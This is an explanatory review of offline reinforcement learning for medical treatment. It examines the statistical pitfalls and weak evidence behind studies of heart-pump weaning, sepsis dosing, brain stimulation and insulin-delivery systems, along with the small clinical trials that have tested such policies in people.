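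Most research on RL in healthcare stops at testing on past patients' records. Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, reviewed 50 offline RL studies published between 2016 and 2026. Forty-five evaluated their policies on historical data alone, two used a simulated environment, and three ran a prospective trial in people.

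### Why offline learning overrates rare treatments

Many RL algorithms learn a value $Q(s,a)$, the total future reward to expect after action $a$ in state $s$. For each recorded step with reward $r$ and next state $s'$, they move $Q(s,a)$ towards

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

The algorithm picks the dose with the highest estimated value, and that estimate tends to be too high. Suppose ten doses are equally good for a patient, and the estimated value of each has a random error with a standard deviation of one point. The highest of the ten estimates will be about 1.5 points too high on average.

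The largest errors are usually in the estimates for the rarest doses. Suppose 1,000 patients in the records received 2 units of insulin at a glucose of 250 mg/dL and three received 8 units. If those three happened to eat soon afterwards, 8 units will look like an excellent dose. The formula then carries the error back to every state that leads to this one. A neural network also extrapolates from the doses patients received to assign values to doses nobody received.

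An algorithm that could experiment would try the 8 units, observe the low glucose and correct its estimate, but one that learns only from fixed records can't correct the estimate until a patient gets the dose.

### Pessimism and its two assumptions

The main remedy is to assume the worst about whatever the records seldom contain. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) lowers the estimated value of actions outside the data. Other methods subtract a penalty from the reward,

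$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a)$$

where $u$ is large when few records resemble the combination of state and action, and $\lambda$ sets the degree of caution. A third group forbids such combinations outright. The more pessimistic the method, the closer the policy stays to past treatment, and so the less it can improve on it.

The guarantees for these methods depend on two assumptions. The first is coverage, which means that if $\mu$ is the policy that produced the records and $\pi$ is the new one, $\mu(a \mid s)$ must be above zero wherever $\pi(a \mid s) > 0$. In practice, it has to be well above zero. Zhao points out that millions of records can contain almost no evidence about a rare action in a rare state.

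The second assumption is that the recorded state contains everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome. This fails if, for example, 2,000 patients look identical in the records, but doctors could see at the bedside that half were sicker and gave the drug mostly to them.

| | Given the drug | Died | Not given the drug | Died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sicker patients | 900 | 360 (40%) | 100 | 50 (50%) |
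| Less ill patients | 100 | 5 (5%) | 900 | 90 (10%) |
| All, as recorded | 1,000 | 365 (36.5%) | 1,000 | 140 (14%) |

The drug reduces deaths in both groups, but in the records it seems to more than double them. An offline algorithm would therefore learn to withhold it. Pessimism wouldn't prevent this, because the records contain 1,000 examples of each choice and neither looks unusual.

Logs from closed-loop devices come closer to meeting the second assumption, because when a pump computes each dose from its own readings, no unrecorded factor influences the dose. But if the pump always gives the same dose for the same readings, the log has no data on other doses for those readings, and coverage fails. Small random variations in the dose would restore coverage, though they are easier to justify in a brain stimulator than in an insulin pump.

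### Importance sampling

The classic method of off-policy evaluation reweights past patients. If the new policy would choose a certain dose twice as often as the doctors did, each patient who received that dose counts double. For $n$ patients with $T$ decisions each, the estimated value of the new policy is

$$\hat V(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})}{\mu(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})}\right)G_i$$

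where $G_i$ is the total reward that patient $i$ actually obtained. When both assumptions hold and $\mu$ is known, the estimate is correct on average.

A patient's weight is the product of the ratios for each decision, so it can grow quickly with the number of decisions. Suppose doctors chose between a high and a low dose by tossing a coin, and the new policy always gives the high one. Each high dose has a ratio of 2, so after ten decisions, a patient who happened to get the high dose every time has a weight of $2^{10}$ = 1,024, and everyone else has a weight of zero. Among 1,024 patients, an average of one would have got the high dose all ten times, and the estimate would depend entirely on how that person fared. There is also a 37% chance that there would be no such patient.

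An insulin pump makes a decision every five minutes, or 288 a day. Even if every ratio were only 1.05, multiplying the ratios for a single day would give a weight of about 1.3 million.

With hospital records, the probability that doctors would choose each treatment is also unknown, so the analyst has to estimate it. Tumay, Sun and colleagues (2025) note in *Guardian-regularized Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Smart Weaning of Mechanical Circulatory Devices* that these estimates are worst for rarely chosen treatments, which also have the largest weights.

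The main alternative to importance sampling is to learn a model from the records and use it to evaluate the policy. Some analysts build a simulator of the patient. Others use fitted Q-evaluation, which trains a network to predict the new policy's total reward directly. Both give steadier estimates than importance sampling, but the estimates are only as accurate as the model. Doubly robust methods combine importance sampling with a model. Zhao recommends reporting at least two kinds of estimate, and warns that they can agree and still rest on the same false assumptions.

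### CORMPO and the heart pump

Tumay and colleagues applied offline RL to a temporary heart pump, which doctors thread into the left side of the heart when the heart is too weak to supply the body with blood. This condition, cardiogenic shock, has historically killed 50% to 80% of patients. As the heart recovers, doctors lower the pump's speed in steps, from level P9 towards P2. How they do this varies widely, and lowering the speed too early can leave the organs with too little blood.

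The records covered 379 patients for an average of 65.5 hours each. Tumay and colleagues reduced 12 signals, such as blood pressure and heart rate, to one value every ten minutes. They then trained a neural network, which they call a digital twin, to predict the next hour from the previous hour and the chosen pump level. Their algorithm, CORMPO, learns a policy on this twin. The reward is higher for healthy blood pressure, heart rate and pulse strength, and for gradual reductions in pump speed while the patient is stable.

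CORMPO implements pessimism with the penalty formula above, setting $u(s,a) = \tau - \log p(s,a)$. Here $p$ is the density of the records around a combination of patient state and pump level, and $\tau$ is a threshold. This gives a small bonus to combinations that are common in the records and penalises rare ones. Tumay and colleagues chose density because other methods penalise the model's uncertainty, which is also high when patients resemble those in the records but are unpredictable.

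They prove that

$$\eta(\pi) \ge \tilde\eta(\pi) - \frac{\gamma c\,\epsilon + \beta}{1-\gamma}$$

where $\eta$ is the expected total reward in real patients and $\tilde\eta$ is the penalised total on the twin. $\epsilon$ is the twin's error even where data are plentiful, $c$ is the largest possible total reward, and $\beta$ corrects for the bonuses. The proof assumes that the twin's error grows no faster than the penalty as the data thin out.

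This bound limits how low the average reward can be, but not how many patients come to harm. It can also be very loose. With $\gamma$ = 0.99 and rewards between −2 and 2, the total reward must lie between −200 and 200, but the margin is 19,800 times $\epsilon$. Although $\epsilon$ can be as large as 2, the bound becomes uninformative once $\epsilon$ passes about 0.02, because the margin is then wider than the whole range of possible rewards.

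The table shows how policies trained on the real records performed in six-hour runs on the twin. Behavioural cloning copies the doctors' actions, MBPO learns on a model without penalising its uncertainty, MOPO adds that penalty, and SVR lowers the estimated value of actions the records do not cover.

| Policy | Physiological reward | Penalty for abrupt changes (lower is better) | Weaning score |
|---|---|---|---|
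| Doctors' own choices | 0.557 | 1.79 | 0.053 |
| Behavioural cloning | 0.175 | 0.068 | 0.345 |
| MBPO | 0.420 | 0.459 | 0.147 |
| MOPO | 0.373 | 0.984 | 0.042 |
| SVR | 0.530 | 0.599 | 0.166 |
| CORMPO | 0.687 | 0.018 | 0.173 |

Tumay and colleagues report a 28% gain in reward over the other algorithms. They also report an 82.6% improvement in clinical metrics, but that figure covers only abrupt changes, on synthetic data that the twin itself generated.

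CORMPO was trained and tested on the same twin, so a policy that exploited the twin's mistakes would have scored well. The twin's average prediction error was 4.90 when the pump level stayed constant and 7.47 when it changed, and weaning requires changing it. The records also contain few unstable patients on low support, because doctors avoid that combination, so the twin has the least data on what happens when weaning goes wrong.

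Both assumptions are in doubt too, because the data omit the drugs and operations that patients received alongside the pump. Tumay and colleagues say intensive-care doctors have yet to review the clinical metrics. The pump's maker, Abiomed, partly funded the work, and one author was affiliated with the company.

### OGSRL and the 78% cut in mortality

Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*, used far more data, from 18,923 intensive-care stays with sepsis. Their method, OGSRL, chooses doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressor every four hours. They argue that with CQL, a series of ordinary treatments can still bring a patient into a condition that the records don't cover.

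OGSRL closes the gap with a classifier $\hat g(s,a)$ that equals 1 when the combination of condition and treatment lies outside the data and 0 otherwise. It then adds a constraint of the CMDP type,

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\,\hat g(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d_g$$

where $d_g$ limits how much time the policy may spend outside the data. Further constraints concern blood oxygen below 92% and low urine output. Constrained policy optimisation finds the policy, using a simulator that predicts each patient's next state from the most similar past cases.

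With the constraint, the policy earned an average reward of 111, compared with 73.5 for standard care, and matched the doctors' doses, within a tolerance, 55% of the time. Without it, the average reward was 7.7 and the policy almost never matched the doctors' doses.

The headline result is a 78% reduction in mortality, from 6.32% under standard care to 1.38%, but no real patient received the treatment. The 1.38% is the share of simulated patients who reached a state labelled "dead" in the simulator used to train the policy. Each simulation covers about three days, so a patient who would have died on the sixth day counts as a survivor. Gross's model checker calculated a lowest possible mortality of 12.5% in a different model built from intensive-care sepsis records. Part of that ninefold gap probably comes from the length of follow-up, but it also illustrates how much such figures depend on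 the model.

Yan and colleagues prove that a policy that meets slightly tightened limits also meets the original limits in the true system with probability at least $1-2\beta-4\delta$, where $\beta$ is the risk of leaving the data and $\delta$ is the risk of a misleading sample. If both risks are 5%, this lower bound is 70%.

The tightening must cover the simulator's error, which includes a term proportional to $\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/(N h^{28})}$, where $N$ is the number of recorded steps and $h$ is the width over which the method smooths the data. The exponent is 28 because the state has 13 variables, counted before and after each step, and the treatment has two. With $h$ = 0.5, reducing the square root to 0.1 would take about 80 billion steps, but the records contain fewer than 400,000. A larger $h$ would shrink this term but average together patients who respond differently.

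The theorem also assumes that the recorded state is complete. Doctors treating sepsis respond to much that the 13 recorded variables leave out, including antibiotics and the patient's appearance.

### Brain stimulators: predictions checked in people

*Offline Learning of Closed-Loop Deep Brain Stimulation Controllers for Parkinson Disease Treatment* (Gao, Feng and colleagues, 2023) tested its policies in patients and compared the results with its earlier predictions. The study took place at Duke University with four people who had the Summit RC+S research stimulator. The patients' symptoms ranged from occasional tremor to strong tremor that came back within seconds when stimulation was low.

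Every two seconds, the policy received the last ten measurements of beta activity and chose an amplitude between zero and the patient's usual clinical setting. It could therefore give too little stimulation but never more than the patient already tolerated. The reward at each step was

$$R = -\mathbf{1}[\text{beta above threshold}] - 0.3\,a$$

where $a$ is the amplitude as a fraction of the usual setting. Looking at one step alone, the policy gains by switching stimulation off completely if that raises the chance of high beta by less than 30 percentage points. Tremor, hand speed and the patients' own ratings were not part of this reward.

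The team collected its first data with a controller that picked amplitudes at random above a safe minimum. This gave much better coverage than ordinary treatment records, and no hidden medical reasons influenced the choices. Each patient then came to the clinic about once a month and tried two to four policies, with constant stimulation in between. Between visits, the team added the new sessions to that patient's data, retrained the policies and chose which to test next. The team also varied activity and medication to include different conditions in the data.

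A tablet ran the policies and sent each amplitude to the implant over Bluetooth, because Medtronic's research software required Windows. The full network needed at least 120,000 multiplications per decision. To save computing time and battery power, Gao and colleagues also trained a much smaller network, with layers of 20 and 10 units, to imitate it. The two kinds of policy ran for about 15 hours in total across the four patients, in supervised sessions of 5 to 20 minutes.

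Both kinds reduced stimulation energy by 20% to 55%, and the reduction was statistically significant in every patient. Most comparisons with constant stimulation showed no significant difference in beta activity, hand speed, tremor or patient ratings. Gao and colleagues call this non-inferior, but they didn't run a non-inferiority test, which requires setting the largest acceptable loss in advance. A trial with four patients can easily miss a real worsening.

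To predict performance, they built a simulator of each patient from that patient's past sessions. Unlike earlier simulators, it also predicted the hand test, the tremor and the rating at the end of a session. They ran six policies per patient in the simulator and compared the predicted total reward with the total recorded in the clinic. The simulator generally ranked the policies more accurately than importance sampling or dual-DICE, a newer weighting method. The policy it rated highest also generally came closer to the best policy's reward than the other methods' top choices did. Its average error was no worse than theirs.

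Importance sampling's poor performance is unsurprising because a session contains 150 to 600 decisions. The simulator's advantage was clearest in ranking policies. Good ranking is enough to decide which policy to test first, but a safety limit requires an accurate prediction of the level itself.

The conditions were also unusually favourable because the data included random stimulation and sessions with earlier RL policies, the effects appeared within seconds, and a clinician was present. None of these conditions holds for an insulin pump running overnight. The comparison covers only 24 policies in four people, but it is better evidence than any score from an unvalidated simulator.

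Later work has moved towards simpler controllers. The *Proceedings of the 12th annual deep brain stimulation think tank* describe six patients whom the Duke group treated with the same stimulator. The control program, which initially used a proportional-integral rule based on beta power, achieved similar clinical results to constant stimulation while using less power. The adaptive system that the FDA approved in 2025 follows threshold rules. According to the BRAIN Initiative, a US research programme, the early research behind this system drew on a partnership with Medtronic, which made the Summit RC+S.

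Most RL research on stimulators is still done in simulation. In 2025, Ravivarapu and colleagues still listed the need for data, unstable exploration and limited hardware as obstacles. Pan, Schrum and colleagues tried training the first stage of their stroke system on records of earlier stimulation instead of a simulator. This offline version beat the standard algorithms on most tasks but did slightly worse than the version trained on the simulator.

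### How the time step can corrupt the records

Doctors and nurses act at irregular times, but most RL software is designed for evenly spaced decisions. Researchers therefore usually sort the records into fixed intervals, or bins, and average what happened in each. Frost and colleagues found this kind of resampling in 43 of the 50 studies they reviewed. OGSRL's four-hour steps are a typical example.

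Grouping records into time bins can reverse the apparent order of cause and effect. Suppose a patient's glucose jumps at 9:00 and a nurse raises the insulin at 9:14. If the bins run from 4:00 to 8:00 and from 8:00 to 12:00, both events fall in the second bin. The usual method pairs each treatment with the measurements from the bin before, so the extra insulin appears to follow normal glucose, and the jump appears to follow the insulin. A policy could learn from this that insulin raises glucose, an error that Kushner and colleagues found in two forecasting networks.

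Frost and colleagues checked how often grouping data into time bins reverses the apparent order of glucose readings and clinicians' responses, using the records of 12,238 intensive-care patients on insulin infusions. Nurses and doctors typically responded to high glucose within 14 minutes and to low glucose within eight. Even one-hour bins reversed the apparent order in more than 70% of these cases. Averaging also hid many dangerous readings. For example, two hours at 50 mg/dL and two hours at 150 mg/dL average to a healthy 100 mg/dL.

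Frost and colleagues then ran a simulated trial with 30 virtual patients with type 1 diabetes, using 18 for training, six for tuning and six for testing. An RL agent that they had deliberately left imperfect acted as the clinician, adjusting the insulin rate at random intervals of ten minutes to two hours. Its decisions formed the training records, which were used in their original form, split into ten-minute steps, or averaged into two-hour or four-hour bins. They trained three offline algorithms on each version of the records, repeating each combination 50 times, and ran the resulting policies in the simulator.

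With the original timing, CQL and another offline method, implicit Q-learning, clearly outperformed the simulated clinician. After four-hour binning, all three algorithms did worse than the clinician, and up to 60% worse than the same algorithms trained on the original records. Two-hour bins gave intermediate results. Splitting the records into ten-minute steps also worsened performance, even though it involves no averaging, because the policies were trained as if each dose could be corrected after ten minutes, when a dose could last two hours.

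Fitted Q-evaluation did not detect the harm that binning the records did to the policies. On binned records, it predicted that the policies would perform 1.5 to 3 times as well as the clinician, but they only matched the clinician or did worse. Its predictions were reasonably accurate on the original records. Binning had distorted the training and the evaluation in the same way.

The simulation probably exaggerates the effect of four-hour bins, because no decision in it lasted more than two hours and every bin therefore merged at least two decisions. The intervals were also random, whereas real staff act sooner when a patient gets worse. Frost and colleagues did not test methods that learn a model of the patient. Binning should be less of a problem for closed-loop devices, because a pump or stimulator logs its own decisions at regular intervals. The problem remains when developers train on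 hospital charts or add events such as meals and manual doses to the log.

### A screen or a certificate?

Offline studies can identify promising treatments and rule out policies that the data don't support before any patient is at risk. Suppose 10 of 100 candidate policies are harmful, and an offline test rejects 80% of the harmful ones and, by mistake, 20% of the rest. Of the 74 that pass, two are harmful, so the harmful share falls from 10% to 2.7%. Zhao accepts this role for offline evidence and describes a good retrospective result as an early finding, not a failed clinical trial.

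This arithmetic holds only if the test's mistakes are unrelated to how the policies were trained. In Frost and colleagues' trial they were closely related, and the wrong policies passed the test. Choosing the policy with the highest prediction also makes the result too optimistic. If six policies are equally good and the predictions err at random, the chosen policy will look better than it is by an average of 1.27 times the typical error. Zhao therefore wants developers to evaluate policies on patients whose records were not used for training or tuning.

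Pessimism reduces these errors but does not account for the hidden reasons for past treatment. Zhao concludes that an algorithm's conservatism is evidence about its statistical behaviour, "not a certificate of clinical safety". He arranges the evidence for a healthcare policy as a ladder of six rungs, where each higher rung depends on those below. The right-hand column of the table applies this ladder to the studies above.

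| Rung | Question | Position of the three device and sepsis studies |
|---|---|---|
| Formulation | Does the decision problem match clinical reality? | CORMPO's metrics still await review by intensive-care doctors |
| Identification | Can the records support the comparison? | Gao and colleagues randomised the stimulation; CORMPO and OGSRL omit other treatments |
| Estimation | Does the policy improve expected outcomes? | CORMPO and OGSRL each rely on one learned model; Gao and colleagues compared three methods |
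| Stress testing | Does the result survive plausible changes? | CORMPO kept its reward when the synthetic training data were noisy; Gao and colleagues varied activity and medication |
| Prospective study | Does it help in actual care? | Only Gao and colleagues, in short supervised sessions |
| Lifecycle | Does the benefit last after launch? | None |

Zhao's strict standard seems right for devices that act alone. He argues that the more immediate and irreversible an action is, the more evidence it should require, and an insulin dose or a missed shock is both. A more lenient standard is reasonable for a policy that can only reduce stimulation below a tolerated level while a clinician watches. There, Gao and colleagues could accept the risk of running a poor policy for 20 minutes.

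After testing the software on past records and before using it to treat anyone, developers can run it silently. It receives live data from a patient and logs what it would have done, while the existing controller or the doctor keeps making the decisions. This shows how often the policy would go beyond what the past records cover in current patients, and a clinician can review its strangest proposals. It can't show how those proposals would have affected the patient.

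## What happened when RL-designed treatment was tried in people?

After silent testing, the next step is to treat people and see how they respond. Few researchers have done this, and the known trials of RL-designed treatment are all small. In some trials the policy controlled a device, while in others it recommended doses to a person who could refuse a bad one.

### Anaesthesia and advice on insulin

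In 2014 Moore and colleagues reported an early trial in which an RL policy directly controlled the dose of a drug. The policy adjusted the infusion of propofol, an intravenous anaesthetic, to keep healthy volunteers at a set depth of unconsciousness, which a monitor estimated from their brain waves. Moore and colleagues found that the policy controlled depth more accurately and stably than earlier publications on anaesthesia had reported, but their trial had no control group. Anaesthesia is also a relatively safe setting for early trials, because propofol works quickly and wears off within minutes, and trained staff can support breathing if the dose is too high.

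In a proof-of-concept trial published in *Nature Communications*, Al-Dhaleai and colleagues tested an RL system that recommended insulin doses for high-fat meals and exercise to 15 adults with type 1 diabetes. Standard dosing formulas often go wrong in these situations because fat delays the rise in glucose and exercise can lower glucose for hours afterwards. A trial of this size mainly shows whether people can use the advice.

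In *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested RL-DITR, a system that recommends doses of injected insulin for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. They trained it on the records of 12,981 inpatients, covering about 120,000 treatment days. One part of the system learned to predict a patient's glucose, and they trained the dosing policy on these predictions. To keep the doses within a reasonable range, they also rewarded the policy for choosing doses similar to the doctors'.

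Before the trial, researchers tested the system on records held back from training. Its glucose predictions were wrong by an average of 2.13 mmol/L (38 mg/dL), so the policy had been trained on a rough simulation of a patient. An expert panel then set reference doses for 40 patients and compared them with the doses chosen by RL-DITR and 15 doctors. RL-DITR's doses differed from the panel's by an average of 1.18 units, compared with 1.46 for junior doctors, 1.27 for intermediate doctors and 0.95 for senior doctors.

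In the trial, 16 inpatients received insulin treatment guided by RL-DITR. Their mean daily glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L (200 to 155 mg/dL), and none had severe hypoglycaemia or high glucose with ketosis, the build-up of acids that can lead to ketoacidosis.

The trial had no control group, so it doesn't show that RL caused the fall in glucose. People with badly controlled diabetes usually improve in hospital, where they eat regular meals and staff adjust their insulin often. In a later randomised trial of another system, senior endocrinologists working without the software kept similar patients' glucose in range 73.6% of the time. The software achieved 76.4%, a difference that could be due to chance.

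It is also unclear how much RL contributed to the policy. On held-back records, RL-DITR's doses differed from the doctors' by only 1.10 units on average, so it may have learned much of its policy by imitating them. Wang and colleagues found that patients did better when their actual dose was close to the one RL-DITR would have chosen. But doctors may deviate more from any formula when patients are unstable, so this pattern could appear even if RL-DITR's doses were no better.

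### The University of Virginia trial

The trial most relevant to RL-controlled devices comes from the University of Virginia (UVA), whose earlier research led to the commercial Control-IQ system. UVA's newer system, AIDANET, combines a phone app, a Dexcom glucose sensor and a Tandem pump, and can dose insulin for meals the user hasn't announced.

A pump that waits for glucose to rise gives mealtime insulin too late. AIDANET therefore has a bolus priming system, which quickly gives part of the insulin when it detects the likely start of a meal. In the original design, this dose is a fraction of the person's total daily insulin, scaled by how likely a meal seems. The experimental version, BPS_RL, uses a policy trained by RL to choose the dose. According to a copy of the registry entry at Syfrah (2024), it uses three days of glucose and insulin data, whereas the original uses only the last 30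 minutes. With the longer record, the policy could learn that someone usually eats breakfast at seven, but it could also give insulin for breakfast on a day when the person skips it.

The plan was for 16 adults with type 1 diabetes to go through three stages:

| Stage | System | Supervision |
|---|---|---|
| A week at home | Standard AIDANET | Baseline use |
| Three days in a hotel | Both versions for 18 hours each, in random order | Staff on site |
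| A week at home | AIDANET with BPS_RL | Remote monitoring |

The main outcome is time in range during the hotel sessions, which run from 6 pm to noon and include dinner and breakfast. If all 16 people complete the sessions, each version will be tested on 32 meals. Each person's result will be noisy, because a single extra hour above 180 mg/dL lowers it by 5.6 percentage points. Participants and staff know which version is running.

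The home stage gives the RL module more time to act but is a weaker comparison because everyone uses the standard version first and BPS_RL second, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Safety and Feasibility of a Machine-Learning Bolus Priming*. A difference between the two weeks could therefore come from changes in meals or activity, or from the rest of the system adapting to the user.

According to UVA School of Medicine's *New UVA Clinical Trial Explores AI-Powered Insulin Delivery for Better Diabetes Care* (2025), a computer simulation helped win FDA approval. The approval was for testing the module in people, which has to meet a much lower standard than approval for sale.

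No results from the BPS_RL trial appear to have been published by early December 2026. The trial was due to finish on 31 July 2025 and was still listed as recruiting when its registry entry was last updated that May. Close Concerns' *ATTD 2026 Day #2 Highlights* (2026) describes a talk on several AIDANET studies by Marc Breton, one of the UVA researchers, but includes no results from BPS_RL. Small trials often take more than a year to publish, so the lack of results is only weak evidence about how the trial went.

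A larger follow-up is at least in preparation. *Effectiveness of Artificial-Intelligence (AI) Bolus Priming* is registered to include 50 adults and run from April 2026 to April 2027, and was listed in April as not yet recruiting. UVA Health has also advertised for volunteers on an undated page, which describes about nine weeks of use and 12 visits, mostly by phone or video. Participants will use their own insulin system for two weeks, standard AIDANET for two and the AI version for four. The record at Tundra Space describes the new module as using "AI learning of meal patterns" and doesn't mention RL. The module may be a development of BPS_RL or may have been trained in a different way, so even a good result might not be evidence for RL.

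### What stayed outside the learned module

BPS_RL controls only part of the dosing. Close Concerns describes three components in AIDANET: a neural network that sets doses from recent glucose data, a module that detects meals and gives boluses, and a third that adjusts dosing to the user's recent responses. RL changes the meal module. Breton told the conference that AIDANET keeps the core safety protections of existing insulin algorithms, though the account doesn't list them. Control-IQ has a separate module for preventing hypoglycaemia, but the public descriptions of AIDANET don't establish that it uses that module.

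The rest of the controller can offset some of the RL module's mistakes. Suppose someone needs 1 unit of background insulin an hour, and the module gives them 4 units for a meal they don't eat. Once glucose starts to fall, the controller can stop the background insulin, but this withholds only 1 unit an hour. Offsetting the mistake would take four hours, and glucose could be dangerously low well before then. A limit on the bolus itself would protect the person much better. The registry entry doesn't include the largest bolus the module can give, or whether another part of the software can block it.

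Participants also need a companion who knows the emergency procedures for severe hypoglycaemia and either lives with them or can reach them within about 30 minutes. Staff monitor the system remotely during the week at home. The trial excludes anyone who has had ketoacidosis, or a seizure or loss of consciousness from low glucose, in the past year. It also excludes people who are pregnant, have advanced kidney disease or are being treated for a seizure disorder.

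These are sensible precautions for a first trial, but they limit what a good result would show. The people most likely to come to harm aren't in the study, and a phone call from the monitoring staff could stop a low from becoming severe. The published results should therefore include how often staff or companions stepped in and how often other software reduced the module's dose. Otherwise, readers can't tell a safe policy from a risky one that others kept correcting.

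### Copying a proven controller

The same group has also tested neural networks that copy an existing controller. The developers run the old controller on a huge number of simulated situations and train the network to give the same doses. This is imitation, not RL, because the training doesn't search for a better treatment. The method is attractive because a small network needs less memory and computing power than the original controller, which would matter even more in an implant.

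Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues (2026) summarise two such trials in *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*. One tested a version of AIDANET with an 11-kilobyte network, about one three-hundredth the size of the previous one. When the researchers compared the two versions' small automatic doses, 99% differed by less than 0.032 units, and there were no differences when glucose was below 70 mg/dL. Six adults used the small network for about 36 hours in a hotel, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Safety and Feasibility Testing of a Smaller Network Version of AIDANET (MiniNET)*, and then for a remotely monitored week at home. Without meal entries, their glucose was in range 67.7% of the time. It was below 70 mg/dL 1.6% of the time.

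The other trial tested the Neural-Net Artificial Pancreas (NAP), a network trained on 4.5 million simulated days to copy UVA's model predictive controller. Fifteen adults used each version for 20 hours, and their glucose was in range 86% of the time with the network and 87% with the original. The network computed a dose in 1.4 milliseconds, compared with 8.3 for the original. UVA Health's *Adding AI to Artificial Pancreas Enhances Efficiency, Study Finds* presents the trial's result as a gain in efficiency. No adverse events occurred.

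A copy is much easier to check than a new policy. Developers can give the network and the original the same inputs, millions of them if necessary, and compare the doses without treating anyone. If the doses are nearly identical, the original's safety record is also some evidence of the copy's safety. BPS_RL can't rely on the old module's record in this way, because it is useful only if its doses differ from the old module's. Al-Dhaleai and colleagues expect machine learning to be most useful in the near term for making proven controllers more efficient, not for replacing them.

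### The standard that RL has to beat

The FCL@Home trial tested AIDANET without RL. Moscoso-Vasquez, Ekhlaspour and colleagues (2026) report this randomised, multicentre trial in *Safety and Feasibility of a Fully Automated Insulin Delivery System*. According to Close Concerns, 34 adults, young adults and adolescents spent five days in a hotel learning to use the system. The trial then compared a week on AIDANET without meal boluses with a week on their usual system, which is designed for users to announce meals.

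The trial met its goal of showing that average glucose on AIDANET would be no more than 10 mg/dL worse. Glucose control was better at night and about the same during the day. People whose diabetes had been poorly controlled gained the most, and in some analyses adults' time in range rose from about 53% to 76%. Breton said that users who still enter meals generally get better results after eating, so there is room for a better priming module. But an RL module has to improve on a system that already works without meal entries.

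Commercial competitors are also close. MiniMed tested its next algorithm, Vivera, in 14 adults for nine weeks, including three weeks with no meal announcements. Time in range was 83% when participants announced every meal and 74% when they announced none, with no severe hypoglycaemia or ketoacidosis. When Vivera detects a meal, it uses a four-hour glucose forecast to limit the bolus. Kwon and colleagues' predictive shield uses the same idea with a two-hour forecast, but Vivera's version came from conventional engineering.

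*On the road to fully automated insulin delivery* (Ibrahim, Beneyto and colleagues, 2026) reviews 69 studies of algorithms that handle unannounced meals. The median algorithm detected 88% of meals, and 93% of its detections were correct. With three meals a day, those figures imply about one false detection every five days per person, or roughly 22 a week among sixteen people. The RL module may do better or worse, but false detections are common enough for a small trial to measure.

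### Seven randomised trials, none clearly of RL

Rodrigues and colleagues searched for randomised trials of AI-assisted insulin treatment up to July 2026 and found seven. They don't describe any of the seven systems as trained by RL.

| System | What makes it "AI" | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| iNCDSS | Machine learning recommends doses to hospital doctors | 76.4% in range, against 73.6% with senior endocrinologists |
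| Small-network AIDANET | A neural network copies a controller | 67.7% in range without meal entries |
| NAP | A neural network copies a controller | 86.1% in range, against 87.3% with the original |
| ABC4D | Reuses doses that worked in similar past situations | No significant gain over a standard calculator |
| PEPPER | Reuses past doses and predicts lows | 62.5% in range, against 58.4%; not significant |
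| exMPC | A neural network predicts lows; a model-based controller doses for exercise | 1.3% of time below range, against 2.5%; not significant |
| Voice assistant | An Amazon Alexa program applies dosing rules approved by clinicians | Best dose reached in 15 days, against more than 56 |

The possible exception is iNCDSS. Like RL-DITR, it recommends insulin for inpatients with type 2 diabetes in China, and both projects have an author named Ying. Rodrigues and colleagues call it "machine learning-driven" without saying how its developers trained it. Doctors approved the doses and accepted 98.9% of its recommendations. Even if the developers used RL, the randomised trial would therefore have tested RL advice rather than an RL controller.

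The voice assistant trial suggests another explanation for results like RL-DITR's, which is that adjusting insulin more often may help patients considerably, even with a simple dosing rule. The assistant had no learned dosing policy, yet fasting glucose fell by 45.9 mg/dL with it and rose by 23 mg/dL with usual care. Participants had an average of 7.3 dose changes with the assistant, compared with 1.6 under usual care. A trial meant to show the value of RL would need a control group in which staff adjusted insulin just as often using a simple rule.

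PEPPER's safety limits restricted a median of 5% of the recommended boluses. This figure gives some idea of how much the limits mattered, and a trial of an RL policy could easily report the same measure.

Rodrigues and colleagues conclude that current randomised evidence suggests these systems are safe, but warn about small samples and short follow-up. Their conclusion holds for common problems, but the trials are much too small to assess the risk of rare, serious ones.

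### What sixteen people can show

Severe hypoglycaemia is a low that a person needs someone else's help to treat. Suppose such events happen independently at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per patient-year, and a trial has a total exposure of $E$ patient-years. The chance of seeing none is $e^{-\lambda E}$. The highest rate that is still compatible with no events, at 95% confidence, makes this chance equal to 5%:

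$$e^{-\lambda E} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{E} \approx \frac{3}{E}$$

Following sixteen people for seven days gives 112 patient-days of data, or 0.31 patient-years. Even if none of them has severe hypoglycaemia, the true rate could still be nearly ten episodes per patient-year, or about one every five weeks, which would be unacceptable for a pump.

The table applies the formula to the other trials, counting only time spent at home on the system under test. The last column shows the upper limit if no severe event occurs.

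| Trial | Exposure | Upper limit per patient-year |
|---|---|---|
| Small-network AIDANET, 6 people for a week | 0.11 patient-years | 26 |
| BPS_RL, 16 people for a week | 0.31 | 9.8 |
| FCL@Home, 34 people for a week | 0.65 | 4.6 |
| Vivera, 14 adults for nine weeks | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| AIDANET AI follow-up, 50 people for four weeks | 3.8 | 0.8 |
| Control-IQ, 112 people for six months | 56 | 0.05 |

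The Control-IQ figures come from a trial of 168 people described in UVA Health's *Artificial pancreas system better controls blood glucose levels than current technology*. Of these, 112 were assigned to the automated system, according to *Continuous glucose monitoring, automated insulin delivery, and remote care in adolescents*. Nobody in the trial had severe hypoglycaemia. Staff did not monitor the system remotely, so the result is closer to ordinary use. One person on the automated system developed ketoacidosis after a fault in the insulin delivery equipment, which a week-long trial would probably have missed.

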